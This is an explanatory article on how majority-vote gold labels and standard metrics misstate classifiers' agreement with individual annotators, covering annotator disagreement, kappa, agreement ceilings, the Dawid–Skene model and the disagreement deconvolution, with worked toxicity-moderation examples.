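# Why machine-learning scores differ from people's judgements of quality, and how the two can be reconciled

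## Labels, gold answers and scores

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as email into spam and not spam, scans into healthy and diseased, or online comments into toxic and acceptable. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have already sorted, which is called "supervised" machine learning. Developers then test the program on examples it did not see in training and report how well its answers match people's. The score can be very high even when the people who use the system, or whose comments it takes down, find it wrong much of the time. This is partly because developers usually reduce several people's judgements to one answer per item, and partly because the score may leave out things people care about.

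### From several opinions to one answer

Annotators, or raters, label the items in a dataset. Some are specialists, but many are crowd workers paid a small sum per item. When several annotators label the same item, they sometimes disagree, so the dataset's builders need a rule for deciding on one "correct" answer, called the gold label. The most common rule is a majority vote. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) found that 34% of the labelled datasets they reviewed used majority voting, while 14% used manual curation. In 46% of cases, the builders had not clearly reported how they settled the labels.

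Other builders discard disputed items. According to *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023), several editions of the Recognizing Textual Entailment challenge, a language-understanding test, did this. A score on the remaining items describes only those on which people agreed. Many items never get a second opinion. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) described it as standard practice for the vast majority of examples, often more than 90%, to be seen by only one annotator each.

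A small example shows what a majority vote does. Ten people judge three comments, and a classifier then makes its own predictions.

| Comment | Annotators who say "toxic" | Gold label | Classifier's prediction | Annotators who agree with the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | toxic | toxic | 9 of 10 |
| B | 4 of 10 | not toxic | not toxic | 6 of 10 |
| C | 1 of 10 | not toxic | not toxic | 9 of 10 |

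The classifier matches all three gold labels, a score of 100%, and 24 of the thirty individual judgements, a score of 80%. This difference of 20 percentage points is the disagreement gap.

Dataset builders can keep more than the gold label. A soft label is the share of annotators who chose each category, so comment B's would be 40% toxic and 60% not toxic. Individual labels record which annotator chose which category, so only they can show whether the one person who objected to comment C was among the four who objected to comment B.

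Majority labels in real datasets can also have narrow support. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, describe an emotion-recognition study in which the average rater agreed with the majority less than half the time. In a radiology study with 13 experts and 427 images, no radiologist matched the majority diagnosis in more than 89% of cases.

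### The standard scores

When a classifier chooses between two categories, developers treat one as "positive"; here it is "toxic". A true positive (TP) is a toxic comment that the classifier flags, and a false positive (FP) is an acceptable comment that it flags. A false negative (FN) is a toxic comment that it doesn't flag, and a true negative (TN) is an acceptable comment that it doesn't flag. In all four definitions, "toxic" means toxic according to the gold label.

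Suppose a test set has 100 comments, of which 10 carry the gold label "toxic". The classifier flags 16 comments and is right about 8 of them. That makes 8 true positives, 8 false positives, 2 false negatives and 82 true negatives.

| Metric | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all items | 90% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 50% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.62 |

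A program that never flagged anything would also reach 90% accuracy on these comments. For this reason Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* recommends precision and recall over accuracy when one category is much rarer than the other.

Many classifiers give each comment a number, and the developer chooses a threshold above which a comment counts as toxic. ROC AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well those numbers rank the comments, without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen comment labelled toxic gets a higher number than a randomly chosen comment labelled non-toxic, so a perfect ranking scores 1.0 and random numbers would give about 0.5.

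All of these metrics treat the gold label as correct. On the three comments above, precision, recall and F1 are perfect, and so is ROC AUC if the classifier ranks comment A highest. Measured against the thirty individual judgements, precision is 90% (9 of 10) but recall is only 64%, because the classifier's label matches only nine of the annotators' fourteen "toxic" judgements. Gordon and colleagues (2021) found a similar gap on a real toxicity task, where ROC AUC was .95 by the usual method and .73 once they took individual annotators' views into account.

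### Why annotators disagree

*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) summarises one of several schemes for classifying the causes of disagreement, Aroyo and Welty's, which has three sources: the item, the guidelines and the annotator. For judging a score, it helps to separate annotators' mistakes from their sincere differences of opinion, which makes four sources.

The simplest disagreements come from slips, as when an annotator misreads a comment, clicks the wrong button or stops paying attention. Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, give the example of a tweet about art across the world that somebody had marked as offensive. Researchers can look for slips by showing people the same item again and counting how often their answers change, known as the self-disagreement rate. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, cite a study that put this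 rate at around 25% across four language tasks. These changes may not all be due to carelessness, since a person torn over a hard item may also answer differently the next day.

Some items are ambiguous, so people label them differently. Aroyo and Welty asked people which medical relation a sentence expressed between two marked terms. One sentence reported that, with antibiotics in short supply during the Second World War, people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. A reader who thinks it through can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, but a literal reader will find that the sentence doesn't say so. Nobody disagreed when another sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Missing context can also cause disagreement, for instance when a tweet comes from the middle of a thread.

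Instructions can also be unclear, so each annotator interprets them differently. In the same medical task, the annotators had to choose between "cause" and "side effect". The two relations had distinct definitions, but most experts could not tell which one a given sentence expressed.

Finally, some annotators have settled differences of opinion. They understand the task and the comment, and they would give the same answer tomorrow. For example, one may find a swear word hurtful while another considers it filler.

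Majority voting works well against careless mistakes. If ten people each independently mislabel one item in ten, five or more of them will mislabel the same item fewer than two times in a thousand. When annotators disagree because their opinions differ, the majority label only reflects which opinion was more common among those who happened to take part.

Sandri and colleagues had a linguist read 2,574 tweets on which crowd workers had disagreed about offensiveness and assign a likely reason for each disagreement. The linguist attributed 66% to subjectivity, 20% to ambiguity and 14% to missing information. Only 12, about half a percent, looked like the result of sloppy work. Sloppy work is surely more common in crowdsourcing generally, because the dataset's makers had used strict checks to keep careless workers out. The linguist also inferred the reasons from the text without asking the annotators,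 and found more than one plausible reason for about 40% of the tweets.

The pattern extends beyond offensive language to preference data, which chatbot developers collect by asking people to compare two answers to the same request. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in one such dataset and 24% in another. The most common reason was length, with some people wanting a full answer and others a short one. Requests that could be read in more than one way accounted for about a fifth of the cases. The paper's "errors" category mostly covered mistakes in the chatbot's answers, which some annotators missed or minded less than others did.

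### Agreement beyond chance

Dataset builders usually judge the quality of their labels by how far the annotators agree. A raw percentage can flatter them, because two people who both answer "not toxic" nearly every time will agree often even if they read nothing. Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction, compares the agreement between two annotators with what chance would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

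Pₒ is the share of items on which the two annotators agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each used every label as often as before but assigned the labels at random. Suppose each annotator calls 20 of 100 comments toxic, and they agree on 10 toxic comments and 70 acceptable ones. Then Pₒ is 0.80, Pₑ is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, and kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. If each had called half the comments toxic and they had still agreed on 80, Pₑ would be 0.50 and kappa 0.60. The same raw agreement can therefore give quite different kappas, depending on how rare a category is.

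A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It also works with missing labels and with ordered scales, where a 4 is closer to a 5 than to a 1.

For the ten annotators and three comments above, Fleiss' kappa also happens to be 0.38. The formula uses only the vote counts, so kappa would be the same whatever the reason for the four "toxic" votes on comment B. Four people may have clicked carelessly. The comment may quote someone else and only some readers noticed, or the guidelines may not have mentioned insults aimed at politicians. Or four of the ten annotators may sincerely find the comment toxic.

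Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) made the same point with real annotators in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What the group received | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
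| A question about criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

No one could tell from the 0.20 and the 0.15 alone that one group had been free to give its opinion while the other was trying to apply a definition with too little detail. Röttger and colleagues think both groups relied on personal views, because the groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided their members.

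The 0.78 is not proof of better labels. Agreement shows that annotators apply a scheme consistently, which they can do even if the scheme is biased or too simple (James 2026, *Counting on Consensus*). Aroyo and Welty give an example of what they call "perfuming the agreement scores". The guidelines for one dataset told annotators to assume that geographic relations never change, so annotators had to mark Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington in a sentence about her getting away from it.

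### From noise to information

For a long time most researchers treated disagreement as noise around a hidden true answer. A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, and that many others built on, estimates each annotator's error rates in order to recover that answer. Aroyo and Welty challenged the premise in 2015. They proposed giving each sentence to a crowd and using the full spread of votes to measure how clear the sentence is; in their experiments the spread stabilised at about 15 workers per sentence. Their evidence shows that many sentences have several reasonable readings. They also claimed that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative", but their evidence does not show this, and their own typhus example includes a sentence that everyone read the same way. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, was more careful, setting errors aside and proposing the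 term "human label variation" for the rest, because "disagreement" suggests that the competing answers cannot all be right. Plank also noticed that many researchers trained models on varied labels but still tested them against a single gold label. Cabitza and colleagues called the view that differing labels can each be valid perspectivism. In its weak form, researchers gather many opinions but may still reduce them to one label. In its strong form, they keep all the opinions through training and testing. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, go further and argue for preserving variation as a value in itself, whether or not it improves a model.

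A social media company that enforces a written policy still needs labels that follow the policy, and Röttger and colleagues consider detailed guidelines the right way to get them. They object to datasets whose makers never decided whether they wanted the labels to apply one rule or record many opinions. Xu and colleagues accept that some settings require a single decision, and suggest following the example of courts, where the majority's ruling is binding and dissenting opinions stay on the record.

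### When everyone agrees and the score still misleads

The metric might fail to measure what people care about even if every annotator gave identical labels, so this problem is separate from disagreement among people.

In the earlier example of 100 comments, if all annotators agree on which 10 are toxic, the classifier that flags 16 comments makes 8 false alarms and misses 2 toxic comments. The program that flags nothing makes no false alarms but misses all 10. Both have an accuracy of 90%. If people think a missed toxic comment is four times as bad as a false alarm, each miss can be given a weight of 0.8 and each false alarm 0.2. The classifier's weighted error total is then 3.2, and the other program's is 8. If people instead think wrongly removing a comment is four times as bad as missing a toxic one, the weights are swapped and the totals become 6.8 and 2, so the program that flags nothing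 scores better.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, state that accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally bad. In criminal sentencing, that would count wrongful release as just as bad as wrongful imprisonment, which few legal systems accept. Yet their language-model survey of 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences found that accuracy was the most common metric for two-way classifiers at two of the conferences, with a share above 50% at both. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, found that researchers often give no convincing argument for the metric they pick, which can make the ranking of systems look arbitrary.

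Keeping every annotator's label would not fix this, because a label records whether someone thinks a comment is toxic, not how much they would mind if it were misclassified. Weighting errors carefully would not help the four people who objected to comment B either, as long as the answer key lists that comment as "not toxic".

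## What mathematics shows about scoring against a majority label

If a classifier leaves comment B up, four of the ten annotators will disagree with it, and if it removes the comment, six will, so at least four disagree whatever it decides. Adding up this minimum disagreement for every comment in a test set gives the limit on how closely any system could agree with the annotators.

### The ceiling on agreement

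Let p be the share of annotators who call a comment toxic. A system that answers "toxic" agrees with a share p of them, and a system that answers "not toxic" agrees with 1 − p. On that comment it cannot do better than the larger of the two numbers, which is the share held by the largest group. Agreement over the whole test set is the average over its comments, so:

agreement ≤ average of max(p, 1 − p)

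With more than two categories, the largest group's share replaces max(p, 1 − p). On the three comments from the earlier example, the largest groups hold 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 of the votes, so the ceiling is their average, 0.8. The classifier in that example reached the ceiling because it behaved like a majority oracle, an imaginary classifier that always predicts the majority label. Further training could not have closed its disagreement gap of 20 percentage points. The ceiling assumes that each comment gets one decision for everybody. A filter that each reader could set separately might agree with all thirty judgements.

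Statisticians usually work with the lowest possible error, the Bayes error, instead of the highest possible agreement. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) writes the Bayes error as the average of min(p, 1 − p), which is 0.2 here. In this formula, p is the true probability of a label, which nobody knows exactly. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) proposed estimating p from the share of annotators who chose the label.

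With few annotators, this estimate makes the ceiling look too high. Suppose a large population splits evenly on a comment, so the true ceiling is 50%. If one person labels it, the largest group holds 100% of the votes. If three people do, at least two must agree, and the largest group holds 75% on average. With ten people, the average is still 62%. Ushio and colleagues proved that this bias is always upward. With m labels per item, it shrinks in proportion to 1/m when opinion is lopsided. Near an even split it can shrink as slowly as 1/√m, so contested tasks need the most labels per item.

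Their work also describes a classifier that seems to beat the ceiling. CIFAR-10H is a set of 10,000 small photographs with around 50 labels each. The Bayes error estimated from those labels was higher than the actual error of an existing image classifier. The annotators saw shrunken, blurry versions of the photographs, while the gold labels in effect described the full-size originals. A ceiling applies only to the people who gave the labels and the conditions they worked in.

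Two annotators drawn at random give the same answer with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never more than the ceiling, max(p, 1 − p), though people often confuse the two. For the three comments, this agreement rate averages 0.72, below the ceiling of 0.8. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two annotators whose answers varied at random around a shared tendency, and trained a model on their labels. The model agreed with the annotators at an average F1 of 0.67, while the annotators agreed with each other at only 0.58. A system can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other and still have room to improve.

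### Metrics on which the majority oracle loses

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes the majority oracle's scores as the highest any classifier could achieve. This is true of accuracy, but not of every metric the paper reports. Here are three ways of flagging the example comments, each scored against the thirty individual judgements.

| Comments flagged | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
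|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only (majority oracle) | 80% | 90% | 64% | 0.75 |
| A and B | 73% | 65% | 93% | 0.76 |
| A, B and C | 47% | 47% | 100% | 0.64 |

Labelling everything toxic gives perfect recall, because false alarms don't lower recall. Flagging both A and B also scores slightly higher than the oracle on F1.

The oracle also has a lower ROC AUC than a ranking of the comments by their share of "toxic" judgements. The thirty judgements include 14 "toxic" and 16 "not toxic", which makes 224 pairs with one of each. ROC AUC is the share of these pairs ranked correctly, with ties counting half. The oracle's yes/no output gives A a 1 and the others a 0. It orders 135 pairs correctly and ties on 84, for a ROC AUC of 177/224, or about 0.79. Ranking by toxic share orders 171 pairs correctly and ties on 42, for 192/224, or about 0.86. The yes/no output scores lower because it gives B and C the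 same value, although four people called B toxic and only one called C toxic.

The same thing happened in Gordon and colleagues' own results on a large toxicity dataset. After they applied the disagreement deconvolution, their method for filtering out annotators' inconsistent answers, a real model had slightly higher recall than the oracle (.499 against .494). Its precision was far lower (.514 against .774), as one would expect if it flagged more comments. Jeong, Cardone and Dytso (2024), in *Data-Driven Estimation of the False Positive Rate of the Bayes Binary Classifier*, are more careful, and call the Bayes classifier optimal "with respect to accuracy".

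If a missed toxic comment is again four times as harmful as a false alarm, the oracle also makes the worse decision on comment B by leaving it up. Across the ten annotators, leaving it up does 4 × 4 = 16 units of harm, while removing it does 6. With this weighting, the system should flag any comment that more than 20% of people find toxic, even when the majority disagrees.

### Averaging scores instead of labels

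If the labels are sincere opinions, a developer who wants to know how often people will agree with a system should score it against each rater separately and average the results. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, proved that even one randomly chosen rater per item gives an unbiased estimate of this agreement. More raters make the estimate less variable, provided the developer doesn't merge their labels first.

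Majority voting biases the estimate because it exaggerates whichever opinion is more common. Suppose 60% of people call each comment in a test set toxic, and a system always answers "toxic". The system agrees with 60% of individual judgements. Its expected score is 65% against the majority vote of three raters and 68% against that of five. The score approaches 100% as the panel grows, while the system's agreement with individual judgements stays at 60%.

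The bias can even reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose that four of ten comments have a majority of 95% and the other six have a majority of 55%. System X matches the majority only on the four clear comments, and system Y only on the six contested ones. Scored against majority labels, X gets 40% and Y gets 60%. Scored against individual judgements, X gets 65% and Y gets 35%, because each of X's mistakes contradicts 55% of the annotators, while each of Y's contradicts 95%.

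Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, keep the majority label but give each error a weight that grows with the margin of the vote. By their formula, a mistake on comment A would carry almost five times the weight of one on comment B. On a toxicity dataset, one of their models got 5.3% of comments wrong, but those errors made up only 1.8% of the total possible weight, so most of them fell on contested comments. The majority oracle would have a total error weight of zero, even though a fifth of the judgements in the three-comment example go against it, because the measure counts only the disagreement a system could have avoided.

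### A perfect forecast can still displease people

Some researchers train models to predict the soft label, so that the output for comment B would be "40% toxic". They then score the model by how closely its predictions match the share of annotators who called each comment toxic. A model that output 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 for the three comments would match those shares perfectly.

A platform still has to keep or remove each comment. If it removes those with a predicted share above one half, it makes the same decisions as the majority oracle, and six of the thirty judgements differ from its decisions. The forecast for comment B was right, but four people still object to the decision. Gordon and colleagues make this argument using the example of YouTube, which must decide whether a video can earn advertising money no matter how well it can predict the split of opinion.

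A model that predicts more accurately what share of people find a comment toxic does not always make better decisions. Suppose the true share is 51% and the threshold for calling a comment toxic is 50%. A model that predicts 49% is off by only two points but goes against the majority. One that predicts 90% is off by 39 points, yet it classifies the comment as toxic, as the majority does. Little is at stake when people are so evenly split, but a developer who compares models only by their predicted shares will miss this difference. The shares are still useful because a platform that knows them can choose a different threshold or see which decisions will be unpopular, but they need to be scored separately from the decisions.

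### The Dawid–Skene model

All of these calculations assume that each vote reflects the voter's real opinion. If some of the votes on comment B were mistakes, the highest possible agreement with people's real opinions is above 0.6. Dawid and Skene (1979) presented a method for estimating such errors in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They devised it for medical records in which the patient's true response was unknown.

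The model rests on three assumptions:

1. Every item has one true label, which nobody sees. A share π of the items are truly toxic.
2. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table with the probability of each answer for each true label. With two labels it comes down to two numbers: how often the annotator says "toxic" when the item is toxic, and how often when it is not.
3. Once the true label is fixed, annotators make their errors independently of one another.

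The formula in *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) gives 21 unknown numbers for ten annotators and two labels, two for each annotator plus π. Dawid and Skene estimated these unknowns by expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps until the numbers stop changing. The expectation step uses the current confusion matrices to estimate the probability that each item is toxic. The maximisation step uses those probabilities to re-estimate π and the matrices.

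Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat label four new comments. The share of "toxic" votes serves as the starting probability.

| Comment | Ann | Ben | Cat | Starting probability of toxic | After one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | toxic | toxic | toxic | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| E | toxic | toxic | not toxic | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| F | not toxic | not toxic | toxic | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| G | not toxic | not toxic | not toxic | 0.00 | 0.02 |

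The maximisation step comes first. The starting probabilities add up to 2 toxic comments out of 4, so π is 1/2. Ann said "toxic" on D and E, which together account for 1.67 of the 2 toxic comments, so Ann is estimated to flag 5/6 of toxic comments. D and E also account for 0.33 of the 2 non-toxic comments, so Ann is estimated to wrongly flag 1/6 of those. Ben's numbers are the same. Cat said "toxic" on D and F, so the corresponding estimates for Cat are 2/3 and 1/3.

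For the expectation step on comment E, multiply π by the probability of each annotator's actual answer, first supposing that E is toxic and then that it is not:

toxic: 1/2 × 5/6 × 5/6 × 1/3 = 0.116

not toxic: 1/2 × 1/6 × 1/6 × 2/3 = 0.009

Dividing 0.116 by the sum of the two gives 0.93. The probability has risen from 0.67 because Cat, the only one who disagreed, now counts as less reliable than Ann and Ben. After another round, Cat's estimated rates of saying "toxic" are 0.53 for toxic comments and 0.47 for non-toxic ones. Both end up at 0.5, the same as tossing a coin, so Cat's votes no longer affect the result. Ann's and Ben's estimated error rates end up at zero.

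Four comments are far too few for real use, but the weighting works the same way on large datasets. It can also overrule a majority. If toxic and non-toxic comments are equally common, and an annotator who errs 5% of the time disagrees with two who each err 40% of the time, the odds are more than eight to one that the first annotator is right.

The independence assumption often fails. If a sarcastic comment misleads most readers in the same way, the model still counts each of their votes as separate evidence and gives the wrong label too high a probability. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model "a simplified version of reality" but notes that it has proved very useful. According to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), nobody knew in 1979 whether the votes were enough to determine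 the confusion matrices, and later researchers found conditions under which they are. Two annotators are too few. With two labels, for example, their votes can combine in four ways, which gives three independent shares for estimating five unknown numbers. When *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method to combine labels from two language models, it took its starting values from 400 human gold labels.

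Other models account for item difficulty. In GLAD, an annotator labels an item correctly with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's ability and β is higher for easier items (*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, 2026). *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) also allows for guessing, because the original model does not reproduce the patterns in real ratings. These models describe annotators' mistakes in more detail, but they still assume that each item has one right answer.

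### When each annotator has their own true answer

Cat may be applying a different standard rather than being careless. Suppose comment E contains a swear word, which doesn't bother Cat, and comment F mocks a religion, which does. Then all four of Cat's labels are correct by that standard. A classifier that follows Ann and Ben would match all four of the Dawid–Skene labels but only 10 of the 12 individual judgements.

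Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put both interpretations into one statistical framework. They borrowed it from survey research and psychological testing, where an observed answer is a true value plus error. In their version with a shared truth, the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t depends on:

μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

| Term | Meaning | Example |
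|---|---|---|
| μ_j | the item's true label | the comment is toxic |
| β_j | difficulty that affects everyone | the comment is sarcastic |
| ρ_i | an annotator's lasting tendency | this annotator often misses sarcasm |
| σ_ijt | passing circumstances | the annotator was tired that day |

These terms add up on a hidden scale, and a further formula converts the total into the probability of a label. A Dawid–Skene confusion matrix is one way of describing ρ_i. In the version with individual truths, each annotator has a true answer of their own:

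μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

Here δ_ij is a stable difference in how annotator i understands item j. The error terms remain because Cat can still click the wrong button.

### Why one label each is not enough

Most datasets record at most one label per annotator per item. The difference of opinion δ_ij and the passing error σ_ijt then each have one value per annotator-item pair, and the label shows only their combined effect.

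Let q be the share of people who really consider comment B toxic, and f the chance that any given answer is a slip. The expected share of "toxic" votes is then q(1 − f) + (1 − q)f. Many combinations of q and f produce the 40% that the annotators gave.

| Explanation | q | f | Expected "toxic" votes | People who change their answer if asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only error | 0% | 40% | 40% | 48% |
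| Some of each | 30% | 25% | 40% | 37.5% |
| Only opinion | 40% | 0% | 40% | 0% |

Asking the same annotators again would help to choose between the rows, whereas recruiting a thousand more would only measure the 40% more precisely. If slips are independent, the self-disagreement rate is 2f(1 − f), so an observed rate gives f, and f gives q. Gordon and colleagues trace this idea to survey research from 1946, which showed that researchers must ask questions about attitudes repeatedly to establish an upper bound on a group's agreement.

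Repetition has limits too, because people may remember their first answer and so look more consistent than they are. It also can't distinguish someone with a settled opinion from someone who misunderstands the guidelines the same way twice. Patterns across many items are similarly ambiguous. Two annotators who often disagree with the rest in the same way may share a point of view, but Chew and colleagues point out that they may also share a bad shortcut or have had the same training.

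Separating these cases requires other kinds of data. Annotators can explain their labels and later judge whether the explanations still make sense to them. If every annotator labels every item, hard items are easier to distinguish from unusual annotators. Records of expertise and background can help show whether a group that disagrees knows more, knows less or has different values.

### Testing which model fits

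Chew and colleagues tried their framework on VariErr, a dataset with this kind of extra information. For each of 500 pairs of sentences, four annotators decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each choice. Two months later they judged whether all the labels and explanations, including their own, made sense, without knowing who had written them.

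Chew and colleagues first counted a label as an error if it differed from the consensus, and found that errors depended more on the item than on the annotator, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale. When they instead counted a label as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, the standard deviations were 0.05 for items and 1.19 for annotators. The same labels can therefore seem to reflect either hard items or differences between annotators, depending on how the analyst defines an error.

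They therefore added a test that did not depend on either definition, and modelled how likely one annotator was to accept another's label. If annotators share one truth, most of the variation should come from the items. If each annotator has their own truth, it should come mainly from the people who wrote the labels and from pairs of people who tend to accept or reject each other's answers. The variance was 0.94 for items, 1.16 for the people judging the labels, 0.23 for pairs and 0.02 for the people who wrote the labels.

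Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the dataset better, and call this "evidence toward, not a proof of" real variation in opinion. The numbers look more like a mixture of shared and individual truths. Items account for about four times as much variance as pairs do, and the large figure for judges could mean only that some of the four were stricter. The estimate of passing error is also weak, because it comes from scoring the same annotation in two ways rather than collecting the label again.

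Even with better data, the choice between the models would depend partly on what the labels are for. Resnick and colleagues give the example of raters who disagree about whether a post is "dehumanizing". One analyst may believe the platform's policy has a right answer for every post, so some of the raters must be mistaken. Another may consider a post somewhat dehumanizing if 60% of raters say it is and very dehumanizing if 90% do. Resnick and colleagues think a reasonable person could choose either view, and their paper gives no formula for choosing between them.

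If someone can find the right answer, for example from a biopsy, developers should score the system against it. If a right answer exists but nobody can observe it, the mathematics gives little help. Resnick and colleagues imagine human labels that are right 90% of the time and a classifier that matches 90% of them. The classifier could be right every time, differing from the labels only where they are wrong. It could also be right only 80% of the time, if it repeats every human mistake and adds as many of its own. They prove that no fixed number of raters is always enough to solve this problem.

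Resnick and colleagues expect such cases to be uncommon, because when nobody can observe the truth, the question is usually a matter of opinion. They also argue that obvious mistakes usually do more harm than borderline ones, which is another reason to score against individual raters. They give no count for either claim, and content moderation under a written policy could be a large exception. A company enforcing such a policy can ask the people who wrote it to rule on comment B, and their ruling would determine whether the four "toxic" votes were right. If the company instead wants to know how many readers the comment will offend, a ruling would not help, and it needs to know whether those four people would vote the same way again.

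## Re-analysing datasets that kept every annotator's label

Some existing datasets include more than one answer from the same person to the same question, because crowdsourcing projects often repeat a few questions to check that workers are paying attention. In 2021 Gordon and colleagues used such repeats to estimate how much of the disagreement in a dataset would remain without people's slips, and scored classifiers against the remaining opinions. Such re-analysis is cheap and can cover millions of labels, but it is limited to the questions the original builders asked and the people they hired.

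### How the disagreement deconvolution works

Gordon and colleagues want to judge a classifier against each annotator's primary label, the one that person would give most often if asked about the same comment repeatedly, attentively and without remembering earlier answers. A dataset records only the answers people happened to give. Some of these are slips, which here include passing changes of heart. The disagreement deconvolution estimates how common slips are and corrects for them. (In signal processing, deconvolution means undoing a blur.)

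The method assumes that a share q of annotators have "toxic" as their primary label for a comment, and that each answer is a slip with probability f. If there are more than two categories, a slip is equally likely to land on any of the wrong ones. With two categories, the expected share of "toxic" votes is again p = q(1 − f) + (1 − q)f, and solving for q gives the corrected share:

q = (p − f) / (1 − 2f)

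With K categories the formula becomes:

q = (p − f/(K − 1)) / (1 − Kf/(K − 1))

The slip rate f comes from the repeats, by solving the earlier formula for the self-disagreement rate, r = 2f(1 − f):

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

The paper works through a comment that six of ten annotators called toxic. The comment comes from a dataset of 1.8 million online comments that Google's Jigsaw unit released to help developers build toxicity classifiers. When people saw similarly contested comments a second time, they changed their answer 29.1% of the time. With r = 0.291, f is about 0.176, so the corrected share of people who consider the comment toxic is (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or about 65%, compared with 60% of the votes.

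The paper reports 54% toxic, 28% not toxic and 18% "non-primary labels" for this comment. The 18% is the estimated share of slips. The other two figures match the formula's 65/35 only after they are rescaled to exclude slips, which gives 66% and 34%, a difference due to rounding.

When the minority's share is smaller than f, the formula gives a negative number, so the method sets that share to zero and treats the annotators as unanimous. For example, if one annotator in ten calls a comment toxic and f is 0.12, the method treats the annotators as agreeing that the comment is not toxic.

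Finally, the researchers build a new test set by drawing ten labels per comment at random in the corrected proportions. They can then use any standard metric to compare the classifier's single prediction for a comment with each of its labels. For the comment above, a prediction of "toxic" would match six or seven of the ten labels. In the Jigsaw analysis, they also drew slips in proportion and discarded them. Unless they drew replacements, comments with many slips ended up with fewer labels and counted slightly less.

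### Two ways to estimate the slip rate

Ideally, every annotator would answer every question several times. The Jigsaw dataset has 100,696 repeat answers, but they are spread thinly over the comments. Gordon and colleagues therefore sorted the comments into 20 groups by the share of annotators who had said "toxic", in steps of five percentage points, and calculated one self-disagreement rate for each group. The 29.1% comes from the group between 55% and 60%. This method assumes that annotators contradict themselves at the same rate on comments that divide people to the same degree. Gordon and colleagues recommend at least ten groups, each with at least 100 repeated items.

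For datasets without repeats, they used matrix factorisation, which recommender systems use to predict what someone will like from the tastes of similar people. The labels form a mostly empty table with a row for each annotator and a column for each item. The program represents each annotator and each item by a few numbers, chosen so that combining them reproduces the known labels as closely as possible. A program that predicted everyone's primary labels perfectly would be wrong only when an annotator gave a different label, so its error rate would equal f.

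Real programs make more errors than that, which pushes the estimate of f up. To offset this, the researchers measured errors on the labels the program had learned from, where it makes fewer than on new ones. On the Jigsaw data, the average f was .222 using new labels, .163 using the learned ones and .122 using the repeat answers.

Matrix factorisation also works poorly for annotators with stable but unusual opinions, because there are no similar annotators to learn from. It treats their labels as errors, so the correction removes their sincere disagreement along with accidental mistakes.

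### Results for five datasets

Gordon and colleagues applied the method to three tasks that involve social judgement and two traditional machine-learning tasks. The scores below are for the majority oracle, which would score 100% on every metric against the gold labels.

| Task | Metric | Raw individual labels | Corrected using repeat answers | Corrected using matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
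| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | ROC AUC | .697 | .734 | .806 |
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | Precision | .710 | .774 | .806 |
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | Recall | .413 | .494 | .623 |
| Credibility of news articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | no repeats | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages (PG13+) | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% | 83.5% |
| Meaning of a word in a sentence | Accuracy | 98.7% | no repeats | 99.7% |
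| Objects in photographs (CIFAR-10H) | Accuracy | 90.1% | no repeats | 91.1% |

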